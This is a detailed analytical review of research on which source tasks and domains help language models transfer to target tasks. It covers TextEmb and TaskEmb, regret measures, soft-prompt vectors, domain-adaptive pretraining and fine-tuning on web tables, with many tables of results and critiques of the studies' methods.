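Vu and colleagues suggest that TextEmb did poorly on classification partly because those datasets are diverse, while many question-answering datasets use Wikipedia and many sequence-labelling tasks use the Penn Treebank. This explanation is puzzling because, if TextEmb measures domain, it should be more informative when the candidates' domains differ than when they are the same. Their other suggestion, that domain may not matter much for transfer between the classification tasks, makes more sense.

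Shared text is a problem for TextEmb in sequence labelling. Seven of the 11 tasks label sentences from the Penn Treebank, so their TextEmb vectors must be almost identical. Because 1,000 sentences are drawn at random from each task, the remaining differences are largely sampling noise, and TextEmb's rank of 5.0 is unsurprising. TaskEmb can still separate these tasks because it uses the labels. In Vu et al.'s map of the tasks, the TaskEmb vectors for the two part-of-speech datasets lie close together even though one uses web text, whereas TextEmb groups the Treebank tasks.

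In question answering, a method may achieve a good rank without comparing sources with the target. SQuAD-2 was nearly always the best question-answering source when targets were limited, so any method that puts it near the top of every list will do well. It's also the largest of the 11 datasets, which is why dataset size (2.3) did slightly better than either vector within that class.

With all 32 sources, a method also has to rank question-answering sources above the others for a question-answering target. TextEmb did this, since adding 22 sources from other classes lowered the best source's average rank only from 2.7 to 4.1. But it may have done so by detecting the input format, without measuring domain at all. Question-answering inputs consist of a question followed by a long passage, while most sequence-labelling inputs are single sentences. BERT's vectors also encode word position, and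 long passages reach positions that single sentences don't. Classification inputs have no common format. Some are single sentences and others are pairs, such as QNLI's, which combine a question with a sentence from Wikipedia. Vu and colleagues didn't test whether TextEmb relies on format, for example by embedding the passages without the questions.

DROP further complicates the comparison because its large gains from sequence labelling with limited data probably come from a flaw in scoring. Vu and colleagues count it as a failure that neither vector predicts these gains. If the flaw does explain them, ranking part-of-speech tagging 20th for DROP is reasonable, but that ranking would still add 1.8 to an average over 11 targets, a large part of a figure like 4.1.

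### Poth et al.: adapters, regret and cheaper methods

Poth, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2021) tested both vectors again in *What to Pre-Train on?*, using BERT-base and RoBERTa-base with 42 source tasks and 11 targets. They trained adapters, small sets of new parameters inserted at every layer, and froze the rest of the model. They trained each adapter on a source task, then on at most 1,000 examples of the target, and averaged the target scores over five runs for RoBERTa and three for BERT.

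For RoBERTa, 53% of the 462 source-target combinations raised the target score and 44% lowered it. Only five of the 11 targets improved on average across all sources, so the choice of source mattered.

Poth and colleagues criticise average rank because it takes no account of what a wrong choice costs. They use regret instead, which is the shortfall from the best possible score when a practitioner tries the *k* top-ranked sources and keeps the best:

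$$\text{Regret@}k = \frac{\text{best score from any source} - \text{best score from the top } k}{\text{best score from any source}}$$

If the best source gives 80 and the first choice gives 76, Regret@1 is 5%. If the best of the first three gives 78, Regret@3 is 2.5%. The table shows average regret over all 11 targets, in per cent. The last column is Poth et al.'s estimate of the computation needed for a new target, relative to TextEmb.

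| Method | BERT: Regret@1 / @3 | RoBERTa: Regret@1 / @3 | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 12.08 / 7.50 | 14.09 / 7.70 | 0 |
| Dataset size | 15.20 / 12.03 | 15.55 / 12.87 | 0 |
| TextEmb | 2.95 / 1.20 | 4.91 / 3.25 | 1 |
| Sentence embeddings | 3.08 / 0.63 | 4.50 / 1.56 | 1 |
| TaskEmb | 3.46 / 1.80 | 18.18 / 5.75 | 30 |
| Brief training on the target from every source | 4.48 / 3.76 | 3.96 / 3.31 | 125 |

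The sentence-embedding method works like TextEmb but uses a model trained to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. It did about as well as methods that need far more computation. With only ten target examples, its NDCG on RoBERTa was still about 73%, compared with 75% with 1,000. However, the embedding model's own training data included entailment and sentence-similarity datasets that are also among the tasks in the study.

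These results weaken the case for preferring TaskEmb. On BERT, the model that Vu and colleagues used, it was no better than TextEmb. On RoBERTa, the source task it ranked first was worse than a randomly chosen one. Poth and colleagues found that RoBERTa's TaskEmb vectors lie much further apart than BERT's, and suggest that this makes similarity less informative.

Some of TaskEmb's regret on RoBERTa comes from a single error. Its average regret for the two sequence-labelling targets was 31.84%, which the published scores can explain only if TaskEmb ranked SNLI first for finding names in news. Training on SNLI cut the name-finding score from 85.7 to 32.3. The SNLI adapter had learnt its own task well, with 91.1% accuracy, and MNLI, the same task on different text, left the name-finding score at 85.6. No measure of domain or task would have predicted this difference between SNLI and MNLI. TaskEmb's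 regret still averages about 14% over the other ten targets.

The retest used adapters, whereas Vu and colleagues had trained the whole model, so it isn't an exact repetition. It also had only two sequence-labelling targets, the class where TaskEmb had been clearly better, and only two question-answering targets, one of which was DROP. Still, a practitioner who chose TaskEmb over TextEmb because of the 2020 results would have used 30 times as much compute for a ranking that was no better on BERT and much worse on RoBERTa.

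Poth and colleagues also tried placing all sources of the target's own type first, where the types were classification or regression, multiple choice, question answering and sequence labelling. This bears on whether TextEmb merely detects format. These are the Regret@1 figures for RoBERTa:

| Method | All 42 sources together | Same type first |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.09 | 6.71 |
| TextEmb | 4.91 | 1.70 |
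| Sentence embeddings | 4.50 | 1.59 |
| TaskEmb | 18.18 | 5.15 |

Knowing only the type of task halves the regret of a random choice, to 6.71. TextEmb had a lower regret (4.91) even without the type, and improved further when the type was given. So text similarity contains some useful information beyond the type of task, but lacks some of what the type provides.

The individual RoBERTa scores for the two sequence-labelling targets allow a rough comparison of shared text with shared task:

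| Source | Relation to the target | Labelling grammatical relations in web text | Finding names in news |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 79.96 | 85.74 |
| Parts of speech, web text | Same text as the grammatical target | 82.25 | 87.76 |
| Parts of speech, news | Same text as the name-finding target | 81.84 | 87.14 |
| Names in user-generated text | Same task as the name-finding target | 77.51 | 87.96 |

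For the grammatical target, part-of-speech tagging raised the score by 2.3 points when the source task used the same text as the target and by 1.9 points when it used news, so most of the benefit didn't depend on a shared domain. For named-entity recognition, the best source was the same task on quite different text, but it was only 0.2 points ahead of part-of-speech tagging on web text.

Poth et al.'s table also includes the transfer that Vu et al. highlighted in their abstract, from part-of-speech tagging to DROP. Training on tagging of web text first raised RoBERTa's DROP score from 43.4 to 44.3, while training on SQuAD first raised it to 57.4. Poth et al. used a different model and training method, but their result fits the view that the rise in BERT's score from 19.4 to 60.0 in Vu et al. had little to do with tagging.

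### Joining text and task in one measure

Lange and colleagues tried to capture both kinds of similarity at once. They train one model on the source and one on the target, and run the target's texts through both. They find the linear transformation *W* that best maps the source model's output vectors, taken before the final layer that assigns labels, onto the target model's. If the two models represent the texts in the same way, *W* is the identity matrix *I*, which changes nothing, so they measure the distance between the models as the size of *W* − *I*. This distance reflects both the text, because the models process actual target sentences, and the tasks, because each model was trained on its own task.

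They tested the joint measure on 33 datasets for tagging names, parts of speech and time expressions. Over three transfer settings, the average rank each measure gave the best source was 3.7 for the joint measure, 3.9 for vocabulary overlap, 5.1 for TaskEmb and 5.2 for TextEmb. When only the domain changed and the model trained further on the target, vocabulary overlap did best at 2.8, ahead of the joint measure at 3.3. The joint measure therefore clearly improved on Vu et al.'s vectors but barely improved on vocabulary overlap, which needs no training.

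Even the top-ranked source may not help, so Lange and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from a similarity value whether transfer would raise the score, lower it or leave it about the same. They then used all the sources it predicted would help. On time expressions in Usenet posts, using these sources added 24.0 points to F1, compared with 10.9 for the top-ranked source alone. For transfer from time expressions to names, the top-ranked source lowered the score by 0.9 points on average, and the classifier correctly rejected every source.

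### Learned prompts as task vectors

In *SPoT*, Vu, Lester and colleagues found a way to represent tasks with less computation. They kept the language model T5 frozen and trained only a soft prompt, a sequence of 100 vectors placed in front of every input. Because only the prompt changes during training, it must contain everything the system learns about the task. The prompt can therefore serve as the task's vector, and it can also be the starting point for training a prompt on another task.

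Vu et al. tested 16 source tasks and ten target tasks on a T5 model with 220 million parameters. Similar tasks had similar prompts. QNLI's prompt was not especially close to SQuAD's, although the two tasks share text, which suggests that prompts reflect the kind of task more than the domain. The correlation between prompt similarity and the benefit from transfer was statistically significant for four of the ten targets. It was 0.7 for STS-B but only 0.3 for RTE.

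With three training runs per source, there were 48 source prompts to choose from:

| Source prompt used | Average target score |
|---|---|
| None | 74.7 |
| Most similar | 76.7 |
| Best of the 3 most similar | 77.5 |
| Best of the 9 most similar | 79.5 |
| Best of all 48 | 80.7 |

The most similar prompt achieved a third of the possible gain. The larger gains further down the table are harder to attribute to similarity, because keeping the best of nine random prompts would also raise the score, and *SPoT* doesn't report that control.

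### Tests on models of 2025 and 2026

In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 12 models of about 7 billion parameters on ten datasets of instructions, code, mathematics and older NLP tasks, and compared the results on 12 benchmarks. The perplexity of the training data, which is low when the model predicts the text well, predicted gains better than the similarity between the vectors of the training data and the benchmark. Data with lower perplexity tended to give larger gains. Domain still had the expected effect, with mathematics data helping on mathematics benchmarks and code data on code benchmarks.

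Unlike similarity, however, perplexity depends on the source and the model but not on the target, so, like dataset size, it gives the same ranking for every target. It can identify sources that are good in general but can't match a source to a task. With only ten datasets, the correlation could also reflect something else that the predictable ones share, such as the style of their answers. The correlation also doesn't carry over to comparing models. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) used variants of a 1-billion-parameter model and found perplexity inadequate for predicting which would do best after fine-tuning.

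Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, tested similarity while holding the domain nearly constant. They had a language model turn passages from 110 papers on the control of movement into eight types of task, including definitions, questions that combine several facts (multi-hop questions) and critiques of a study's methods. They fine-tuned models on many mixtures of these types, each with 6,000 examples and none from the target type. They then used a linear regression to estimate how much each source type helped or hurt each target.

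The effects were large even though all the tasks came from the same papers. On Qwen3-32B, using critiques as the source instead of an average source lowered accuracy on multi-hop questions by 9.7 points, while using definitions raised it by 5.3. In the other direction, using multi-hop questions as the source lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.2 points. Cosine similarity can't represent this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions. *Donors and Recipients* (2025) also measured each direction separately, across tasks and languages, and Siboni and Rostami cite it as further evidence that transfer is often asymmetric.

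They then compared two ways of choosing a mixture. One used the measured effects, and the other used the sources whose average text vectors were closest to the target's. The table gives the gain in percentage points over training on all seven available sources:

| Model | Target | Chosen by measured effect | Chosen by text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Multi-hop questions | 13.2 | 10.1 |
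| Qwen3-32B | Critiques | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | Causal explanations | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Mistral-24B | Multi-hop questions | 17.2 | 7.6 |
| Mistral-24B | Critiques | 7.8 | 0.3 |
| Mistral-24B | Causal explanations | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Each comparison uses one run per mixture, so small differences are weak evidence. Text similarity was useful for multi-hop questions but helped very little with critiques. The similarity method kept the most harmful source in four of eight cases, counting a second set of experiments on medical abstracts.

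This is a hard test for text similarity, much like the Penn Treebank tasks, because the sources differ mainly in what the model is asked to do. A weakness specific to this test is that it scores written answers by how closely they resemble another model's answers, so a source can appear harmful because it changes the form of the answers. When Siboni and Rostami compared only single-sentence answers, the two largest gains from choosing sources by their measured effect remained, but two others disappeared or reversed.

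Measuring the effects directly was practical at this scale. A set of 24 fine-tuning runs took about 22 GPU-hours for the 32-billion-parameter model and gave estimates that worked nearly as well as those from the full set. The mixtures chosen with that model also beat training on all sources in 11 of 12 tests on smaller Qwen3 models. The estimates agreed much less with those from the medical abstracts, so anyone with a new corpus would have to measure again.

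## The two studies side by side

The findings of the two studies conflict much less than citations of them suggest, mainly because the experiments were of different kinds. Gururangan and colleagues varied the text a model trained on before it learnt a task. Vu and colleagues varied the labelled task a model learnt before the target task, which usually changed the text as well.

Short summaries tend to omit this difference. Gururangan et al. continued pretraining on unlabelled text and fine-tuned only on the target task's labelled data. But *Few-shot Adaptation Works with UnpredicTable Data* (Chan, Pieler and colleagues, 2022), a study of fine-tuning on web tables, cites them for the finding that "fine-tuning on domains related to the downstream task leads to performance gains".

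The distinction matters because training on labelled data from a related domain also trains the model on a second task. If a model first learns to judge sentiment in film reviews and then does better on another review task, the gain could come from exposure to reviews or from the sentiment training. If the model has only predicted hidden words in reviews, sentiment training can't explain the gain.

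Chan and colleagues cite Vu et al. once for domain similarity as a predictor of transfer and once for transfer that seems unintuitive. Both citations are fair, since Vu et al. reported both findings.

### What each study varied

| | Gururangan et al. | Vu et al. |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training data | Unlabelled text: 11 to 48 GB from a domain, or the task's own texts | Labelled tasks: 634 to 570,000 examples, or at most 1,000 |
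| What the model predicts in the extra training | Hidden words | The source task's labels |
| Model | RoBERTa-base | BERT-base |
| Targets | 8 classification tasks in 4 domains | 33 tasks in 3 classes |
| Control for extra training as such | A model adapted to a distant domain | None |
| Choice of extra data | Fixed before the experiment | Best source for each target, picked afterwards |
| Similarity measure | Overlap of frequent words | Cosine between TextEmb or TaskEmb vectors |
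| Scores | Test sets, 5 runs | Development sets, 1 run with full target data and 20 with limited |

The missing control is a weakness in Vu et al.'s design. They compare a model that trained on a source task with one that didn't, so a gain may come partly from extra training of any kind. This is a particular concern with 1,000 target examples, because the baseline models were still improving when training stopped. On SQuAD-1, BERT scored 12.5 after one pass through the data, 20.8 after two and 26.8 after the third and last. On part-of-speech tagging of the Penn Treebank, it scored 46.5, 80.5 and 85.1 after two, four and six passes. Longer training would probably have raised both baselines and reduced the gains from source tasks.

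*Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) compares longer training with other ways to improve fine-tuning, using BERT-large on RTE, MRPC, STS-B and CoLA. Several of these methods often did no better than longer training, but fine-tuning on MNLI first still improved average performance. Longer training therefore doesn't account for everything that a source task contributes. The comparison covers only one source task and four sentence-level target tasks, so it doesn't show how much of a gain on SQuAD-1 or part-of-speech tagging would remain if the baseline were also trained for longer.

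### Both studies on one scale

The relative transfer gain from DAPT was 19.7% for ACL-ARC, 4.5% for SciERC, 2.8% for ChemProt, 0% for AGNews, and between 0.4% and 2.2% for the other four tasks. The next table compares these gains with Vu et al.'s results for classification and regression, using all the target data in both cases.

| Extra training | Targets | Median gain | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|
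| DAPT on the target's domain | 8 | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Best of ten classification or regression sources | 11 | 1.8% | 6.3% |
| MNLI as the source for every target | 10 | 0.9% | 2.6% |

For a typical target, the two methods gave gains of about the same size. ACL-ARC raises the mean for DAPT, and RTE and WNLI raise it for the labelled sources. The sources in the second row were also picked in hindsight, since the row uses whichever one turned out best. MNLI is a fairer comparison with DAPT because a practitioner could have chosen it in advance, and its median gain is half as large.

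These percentages are still a poor basis for ranking the methods. The ACL-ARC gain, for example, is 19.7% on the test set but only 2.7% on the development set.

A high baseline also limits the possible percentage gain. With 500 labelled examples of RCT, RoBERTa scored 79.3 without adaptation, so a perfect score would be a gain of 26%. The gain from DAPT was 4%. Vu et al. could report an average gain of 56.9% for classification targets with 1,000 examples only because BERT started much lower on several tasks.

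Tasks also differ in how well a model can score by guessing. Training on MNLI raised the limited SNLI score from 46.7 to 79.5, a gain of 70%, while training on NewsQA raised the limited SQuAD-1 score from 26.8 to 79.4, a gain of 196%. But SNLI has three possible answers, so guessing gets about a third right, while giving the same answer to every SQuAD-1 question scores close to zero. Subtracting the guessing score from both SNLI scores makes the SNLI gain about 245%, larger than the gain on SQuAD-1.

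The studies share no target dataset that would avoid these problems. The closest match is between IMDB and SST-2, which both contain text from film reviews labelled as positive or negative. DAPT on Amazon reviews raised RoBERTa's IMDB score from 95.0 to 95.4, and fine-tuning on MNLI raised BERT's SST-2 score from 91.9 to 93.5. BERT is the weaker model and had more room to improve, so its larger gain doesn't show that entailment data is better than reviews for this task.

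### Same text or same task: part-of-speech tagging

Vu et al.'s tables allow a rough comparison of domain similarity with task similarity. The sources fall into a two-by-two grid by whether they share the target's text and whether they share its task. The target here is part-of-speech tagging with 1,000 examples from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of newswire sentences. BERT scored 85.1 on it without a source. In each pair of scores, the first is for the full source data and the second is for 1,000 source examples.

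| | Penn Treebank text | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | All of the target's own training data: 96.7 / – | Web text (POS-EWT): 88.5 / 88.7 |
| Another task | CCG: 89.8 / 88.6<br>Splitting into phrases: 88.9 / 88.7<br>Finding conjuncts: 84.3 / 85.2 | Semantic tagging: 92.6 / 89.6<br>Finding grammatical errors: 87.0 / 85.4<br>Finding names in news: 83.1 / 83.8 |

The top-left score is what BERT achieves without transfer, using all 38,000 of the target's own examples. It gives an idea of how much there is to gain.

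The best source in the grid is semantic tagging, which uses different text from the target but is barely a different task from part-of-speech tagging. The result therefore only appears to contradict task similarity. *Semantic Tagging with Deep Residual Networks* (Bjerva, Plank and Bos, 2016) introduced semantic tagging as labelling each word by its kind of meaning. For example, "every", "no" and "some" are all determiners in the Penn Treebank but have different semantic tags because their meanings differ. Most of the training labels came from a program that applied hand-written rules to part-of-speech tags and name labels. A model that learns to predict these labels must therefore learn many of the distinctions that part-of-speech tagging requires.

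Semantic tagging's lead over POS-EWT is also partly due to its larger training set, and shrinks to 0.9 points with 1,000 examples from each. It is unclear how much the semantic-tagging text differs from the Penn Treebank's, because Vu and colleagues give its domain only as the Groningen Meaning Bank, which is a corpus rather than a kind of text.

CCG, on the other side of the grid, has the same problem because it is close to the target in both text and task. Its data is a version of the Penn Treebank itself, according to *Something Old, Something New* (2021). The task is to assign each word a category from combinatory categorial grammar, and *Exploring the Syntactic Abilities of RNNs with Multi-task Learning* (2017) describes these categories as a fine-grained extension of part-of-speech tags. For example, "smile", "build" and "seem" are all verbs, but they have different categories because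 they combine with other words differently. CCG's good result therefore can't separate the effect of similar text from that of a similar task.

Finding conjuncts is a better example of a different task on the same text. Using it as a source made practically no difference. The score was 84.3 with full data and 85.2 with 1,000 examples, compared with 85.1 without it, so sharing the target's text was evidently not enough to produce a meaningful gain.

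Three more of Vu et al.'s tasks give a cleaner test, because they put different labels on the same Penn Treebank text and have about 40,000 training examples each. They use the tree that describes how words group into phrases. In "the old dog barked", "dog" belongs to a noun phrase, which in turn belongs to the sentence. The first task is to name the phrase directly above each word (its parent), and the other two go one and two levels higher. The table shows their effect on two targets with 1,000 examples, both from the Penn Treebank:

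| Source, full data | Target: part-of-speech tagging | Target: finding conjuncts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 73.3 |
| Parent | 88.5 | 76.5 |
| Grandparent | 87.2 | 83.4 |
| Great-grandparent | 82.8 | 85.1 |

The ranking of the source tasks reverses between the two target tasks. For part-of-speech tagging, which concerns single words, the source task closest to the word worked best, and the most distant one, the great-grandparent task, did harm. The great-grandparent task worked best for finding conjuncts, which requires knowing where longer phrases begin and end. Both rankings hold with 1,000 source examples, although the great-grandparent task no longer harms part-of-speech tagging.

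Domain similarity can't explain this reversal, since all three sources have the same text. A general difference in source quality can't explain it either, because the best source for one target is the worst for the other. This is stronger evidence for task similarity than the comparisons that Vu and colleagues discuss. *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (2019) explains that the conjunct data includes only sentences with a coordination. Its text is therefore a selected part of the Treebank, but that can't affect the comparison among the three sources.

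The effect of text is harder to isolate. POS-EWT is the only source with the same task on different text, and with 1,000 examples it did as well as CCG and phrase splitting on the Treebank's own text. Changing from newswire to web text apparently reduced transfer about as much as a small change of task. But this is a single comparison, and moving between these two kinds of text may be unusually easy for BERT because it had already trained on so much general English.

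### Same text or same task: SQuAD-1

The second example uses SQuAD-1 as the target, with 1,000 training examples. The score without a source is 26.8. Each pair of scores again lists the result with full source data first and the result with 1,000 source examples second.

| | Wikipedia text | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the answer in a passage | SQuAD-2: 86.5 / 48.7<br>HotpotQA: 78.4 / 59.4 | NewsQA: 79.4 / 63.8 |
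| Classifying a pair of texts | QNLI: 57.1 / 30.8 | MNLI: 36.6 / 26.7 |

With 1,000 source examples, NewsQA beat SQuAD-2 by 15.1 points, even though SQuAD-2 uses the same Wikipedia passages as the target. With full source data, SQuAD-2 was ahead by 7.1 points. Two peculiarities of SQuAD-2 explain this reversal better than the idea that domain similarity prevails once there is enough data.

The first is SQuAD-2's nearly complete overlap with SQuAD-1's training questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues count 86,821 answerable questions in SQuAD-2's training set and 87,599 questions in all of SQuAD-1's. (Vu and colleagues list larger sizes for both datasets, without explaining the difference.) A model that trains on all of SQuAD-2 has therefore trained on nearly all of the target's training data, even when the target is restricted to 1,000 examples. As one would expect, its score of 86.5 is close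 to the 87.9 that BERT gets from all of SQuAD-1. Both datasets divide the articles in the same way, so no development questions leak into training, but the result still provides almost no evidence about transfer from similar text.

The second peculiarity affects the smaller sample. About a third of SQuAD-2's training questions have no answer, and when BERT trains on 1,000 examples, it seems to learn nothing except to abstain on every question. It then has to unlearn this on SQuAD-1, where every question has an answer. NewsQA doesn't cause this problem because its creators left unanswerable questions out of the final dataset.

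HotpotQA is a better comparison with NewsQA than SQuAD-2 is, because it also uses Wikipedia but has no deliberately unanswerable questions. With 1,000 examples, HotpotQA scored 59.4, which removes about 11 of the 15 points between SQuAD-2 and NewsQA. With full data, HotpotQA and NewsQA are only one point apart. HotpotQA may be at a disadvantage because its questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, so a small benefit from shared text is still possible, but a large one is unlikely.

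The bottom row of the grid shows how much the task matters. Training on all 105,000 examples of QNLI, which shares SQuAD's text and questions, raised the SQuAD-1 score to 57.1, while training on 1,000 examples of finding answers in news articles raised it to 63.8. QNLI was still much more useful than MNLI, whose text and questions have nothing to do with SQuAD. Some of that advantage may come from the shared text, but QNLI is also closer to SQuAD in task, because recognising a sentence that contains the answer is part of finding the answer.

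### Where the claims fit together and where they conflict

The main findings are compatible, because domain can matter a good deal when the training task is fixed and still be hard to detect when the task varies too. In Gururangan et al.'s experiments, the extra training always consisted of predicting hidden words, so differences in how useful the corpora were had to come from the text, including its domain and features such as document length. In Vu et al.'s experiments, both text and task varied, and some of the tasks differed greatly.

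The conflict is between the papers' broader statements and the results. Gururangan et al. conclude that in most settings "exposure to more data without considering domain relevance is detrimental". Their irrelevant-domain control supports this for unlabelled text, but as a general rule about training data it conflicts with Vu et al.'s results, where training on 1,000 questions about news more than doubled a score on Wikipedia questions. Vu et al. list domain similarity among the factors "crucial" for transfer, but in the two examples above, sources with different text did about as well as sources with similar text when their task was close to the target task.

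Neither study shows whether someone with a new task and a limited budget should collect text from its domain or labelled data for a related task. Gururangan and colleagues didn't use labelled source tasks, Vu and colleagues didn't add unlabelled text, and the papers use different models and target tasks, so their results can't be compared with each other. The two kinds of training might work well together, or one might make the other unnecessary, but neither paper tests them in combination.

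Neither design isolates the effect of domain on transfer between labelled tasks. That would require two kinds of text, each labelled for the same two tasks under the same guidelines and with the same number of examples. Researchers could then fill all four cells of the grid fairly, using another 1,000 examples from the target's own dataset for the top-left cell. The three phrase tasks come close to providing one side of this comparison, because they vary the labels and keep the text fixed. Vu et al.'s collection has no equally clean set of sources that does the reverse.

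## Fine-tuning on unrelated web tables: the UnpredicTable study

Vu and colleagues used only source datasets that researchers had built to train or test language models. Chan and colleagues used sources much further from their target tasks, fine-tuning a model on tables from websites that included a software help site and fan pages for video games. This raised the model's average score on 52 NLP tasks by about as much as training on curated NLP datasets did, which is very hard to explain by domain similarity.

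### Few-shot learning and training for it

In few-shot learning, or in-context learning, a language model gets a few worked examples in its prompt (the text it has to continue), followed by a new case. A prompt might contain 16 film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and end with a review that has no label. The model's parameters don't change, whereas in the 2020 experiments the models trained on the target task's labelled examples.

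Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *MetaICL*, fine-tuned a model specifically for such prompts. At each step they pick a source task, join *k* + 1 of its examples into one text, and train the model to increase

$$\log P(y_{k+1} \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_k, y_k, x_{k+1})$$

where each *x* is an input and each *y* is the right output. The model then gets a target task that it has never trained on, with 16 examples in the prompt. It assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the most probable one counts as its choice.

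Chan and colleagues adopted this method, along with the same model, GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), and the same 52 target tasks. The tasks include classifying topics and sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions, and judging entailment and paraphrase.

### One table, several tasks

The raw material was 50 million tables from a 2015 crawl of the web. In a table that lists similar items, each row can serve as an example, and the task is to fill in one column from the others. Here is a shortened table from Google's help site, support.google.com:

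| Goal | What to do |
|---|---|
| Slow down Google's crawling of your site | Request a change in crawl rate |
| Report spam | Submit a spam report |
| Have a page removed from Google | Submit a URL removal request |

In one task, the model gets several complete rows, then a new goal, and predicts the action. In a second task, it predicts the goal from the action. A table with three columns gives three tasks.

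Chan and colleagues dropped tables that had fewer than six rows, weren't in English, or contained too many numbers, names and symbols. They also dropped tasks where the same input had different outputs, or where one output was far more common than the others. They kept at most 2,500 tasks per website, because one college review site would otherwise have supplied 41% of the total. The resulting collection, UnpredicTable, has 413,299 tasks from 23,744 websites, and most of the tasks have fewer than 50 examples.

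NLP datasets still played a small part in training. Chan and colleagues used 50 of them, none of which were targets, to choose the training settings and decide when to stop.

### Tables against curated datasets

The first experiment used 5,000 tasks from the collection. The table gives average scores for five overlapping groups of targets, with the number of targets in brackets. All rows except the first show results for prompts that included examples.

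| Fine-tuning data | Small datasets (26) | Classification (20) | Question answering (22) | Entailment (8) | Paraphrase (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no examples in prompt | 34.9 | 34.2 | 40.4 | 25.5 | 34.2 |
| None | 38.2 | 37.4 | 40.2 | 34.0 | 33.7 |
| NLP datasets from outside the group | 43.2 | 38.2 | 38.7 | 49.0 | 33.1 |
| NLP datasets of the group's own kind | – | 43.4 | 45.9 | – | – |
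| 5,000 web-table tasks | 43.7 | 46.1 | 42.3 | 36.3 | 45.7 |

Training on web tables raised the score in all five groups, and in four of them it beat training on NLP datasets from outside the group. The exception was entailment, where curated datasets raised the score by 15 points and web tables by only 2.3. On classification, training on web tables also beat training on other classification datasets.

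Chan and colleagues then trained models on many other selections of data and tested each one on all 52 targets. These are the changes from GPT-2's score without fine-tuning, in points:

| | 5,000 web-table tasks | 40 NLP datasets | support.google.com only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean change | +5.6 | +6.7 | +7.5 |
| Median change | +2.8 | +3.5 | +3.6 |
| Largest gain | +43.0 | +44.7 | +47.1 |
| Largest loss | −17.3 | −12.5 | −10.0 |
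| Targets improved, of 52 | 33 | 32 | 37 |

The gains were very uneven. A fifth of the targets accounted for 60 to 80% of the total improvement, and whichever source was used, at least 15 targets did not improve.

With ten examples per task, increasing the number of web-table tasks from 40 to 5,000 didn't improve average performance, and going beyond 5,000 lowered it.

The average for support.google.com is probably a little too high, so its lead over the NLP datasets is somewhat doubtful. Chan and colleagues identified it as the best of 20 websites from its scores on the same 52 targets, and the gains from Vu and colleagues' best sources have the same problem. But other narrow sources also did well. Tables from mmo-champion.com, a site about online games, and Bulbapedia, a Pokémon encyclopaedia, were about as useful as the 5,000 mixed tasks. A typical mmo-champion.com task is to say which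 part of the body a piece of game equipment goes on.

### Quality, diversity and topic

Chan and colleagues looked for a property that would distinguish helpful sources from unhelpful ones, and quality was one candidate. They sorted 2,000 tasks into high, medium and low quality, then trained on 200 from each class. A high-quality task was one that a person could answer and that required a useful skill, such as naming the subject of a geographical fact. Low-quality tasks included trivia and tables so arbitrary that a reader could not tell if the outputs had been shuffled. Results from the high- and low-quality sets differed by less than one point, and the high-quality set did no better than random tasks.

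Diversity didn't help much either. Fine-tuning on only one task from each website gave about the same result as sampling from the whole collection, and the best narrow sources beat both.

To study the effect of topic, Chan and colleagues averaged GPT-2's vectors for each task's text, grouped similar tasks into 30 clusters, and trained on each cluster separately. They also compared individual websites. Four of the five most helpful sources were about software, though none of the target tasks is. Sites that looked more relevant, such as Wikipedia and the flashcard site studystack.com, gave below-average gains. The two worst sources, both curated NLP datasets, lowered the average score. One of them, Yahoo Answers Topics, involves identifying a text's topic, as do several of the target tasks.

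Clusters 3 and 7 offer a useful comparison that the paper doesn't discuss. Both consist largely of tables about web cookies, and both have the model predict what a cookie does from its name. Yet cluster 7 was among the most helpful sources and cluster 3 among the least helpful. Topic and task are nearly the same, so neither kind of similarity can explain the difference. The most likely reason is repetition, since the sample tasks from cluster 3 seem to be copies of one standard table from different shops, with the same rows in each. A model can memorize these rows without using the examples in the prompt.

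### The argument against domain adaptation

Chan and colleagues conclude that the model was getting better at few-shot learning in general, rather than adapting to a domain. If it had been adapting to a domain, a source should mainly have helped targets with similar text, and sources with different text should have helped different targets. Instead, software documentation helped with news, science questions and product reviews, and sources that had nothing in common tended to help the same targets. For example, the documentation on wiki.openmoko.org and LAMA-TREx, a dataset of encyclopaedic facts, shared eight of their ten most improved targets, while two random sets of ten from 52 would share about two.

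I think the conclusion is mostly right, but the overlap is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Every gain is measured from the same baseline, GPT-2's score without fine-tuning. If that score was unusually low on a target, almost any training that helped at all would put the target near the top of the list. So the overlap may reflect GPT-2's low initial scores more than what it learned from the sources.

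The sources also differed a lot in how much they helped with a given target. On AG News, the news-topic task that Gururangan and colleagues also used, the median source gave a score of 42 and the best gave 63. An improvement shared by all sources can't explain that 21-point difference. Domain similarity doesn't seem to explain it either, because the best source was the cookie tables in cluster 7. That cluster was also best for judging whether Amazon reviews are positive.

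Chan and colleagues show that a source can help without resembling the target. Their results don't show how much more a similar source would have helped, because the study has no equivalent of Gururangan et al.'s wrong-domain control, such as a comparison of tables about news with tables about cookies for AG News. Chan and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that their results contradict Gururangan et al.'s view of domain similarity as the key to transfer.

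The criticism of Vu and colleagues is fairer. In Chan et al.'s experiments, unintuitive transfer "appears to be the norm rather than the exception", which they see as a gap in what domain similarity can predict. However, they judged by eye which sources were unrelated to which targets, and didn't test whether a measure such as TextEmb would have ranked the sources correctly.

### What GPT-2 was getting wrong

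Chan and colleagues call their scores accuracy, but their baselines almost exactly match those of Min and colleagues (2021), who use macro-F1 for classification. This affects how to read a low score. On a task with two equally common labels, always giving the same answer yields 50% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 33.3. GPT-2 without fine-tuning scored 33.7 on the paraphrase tasks, which all have two labels.

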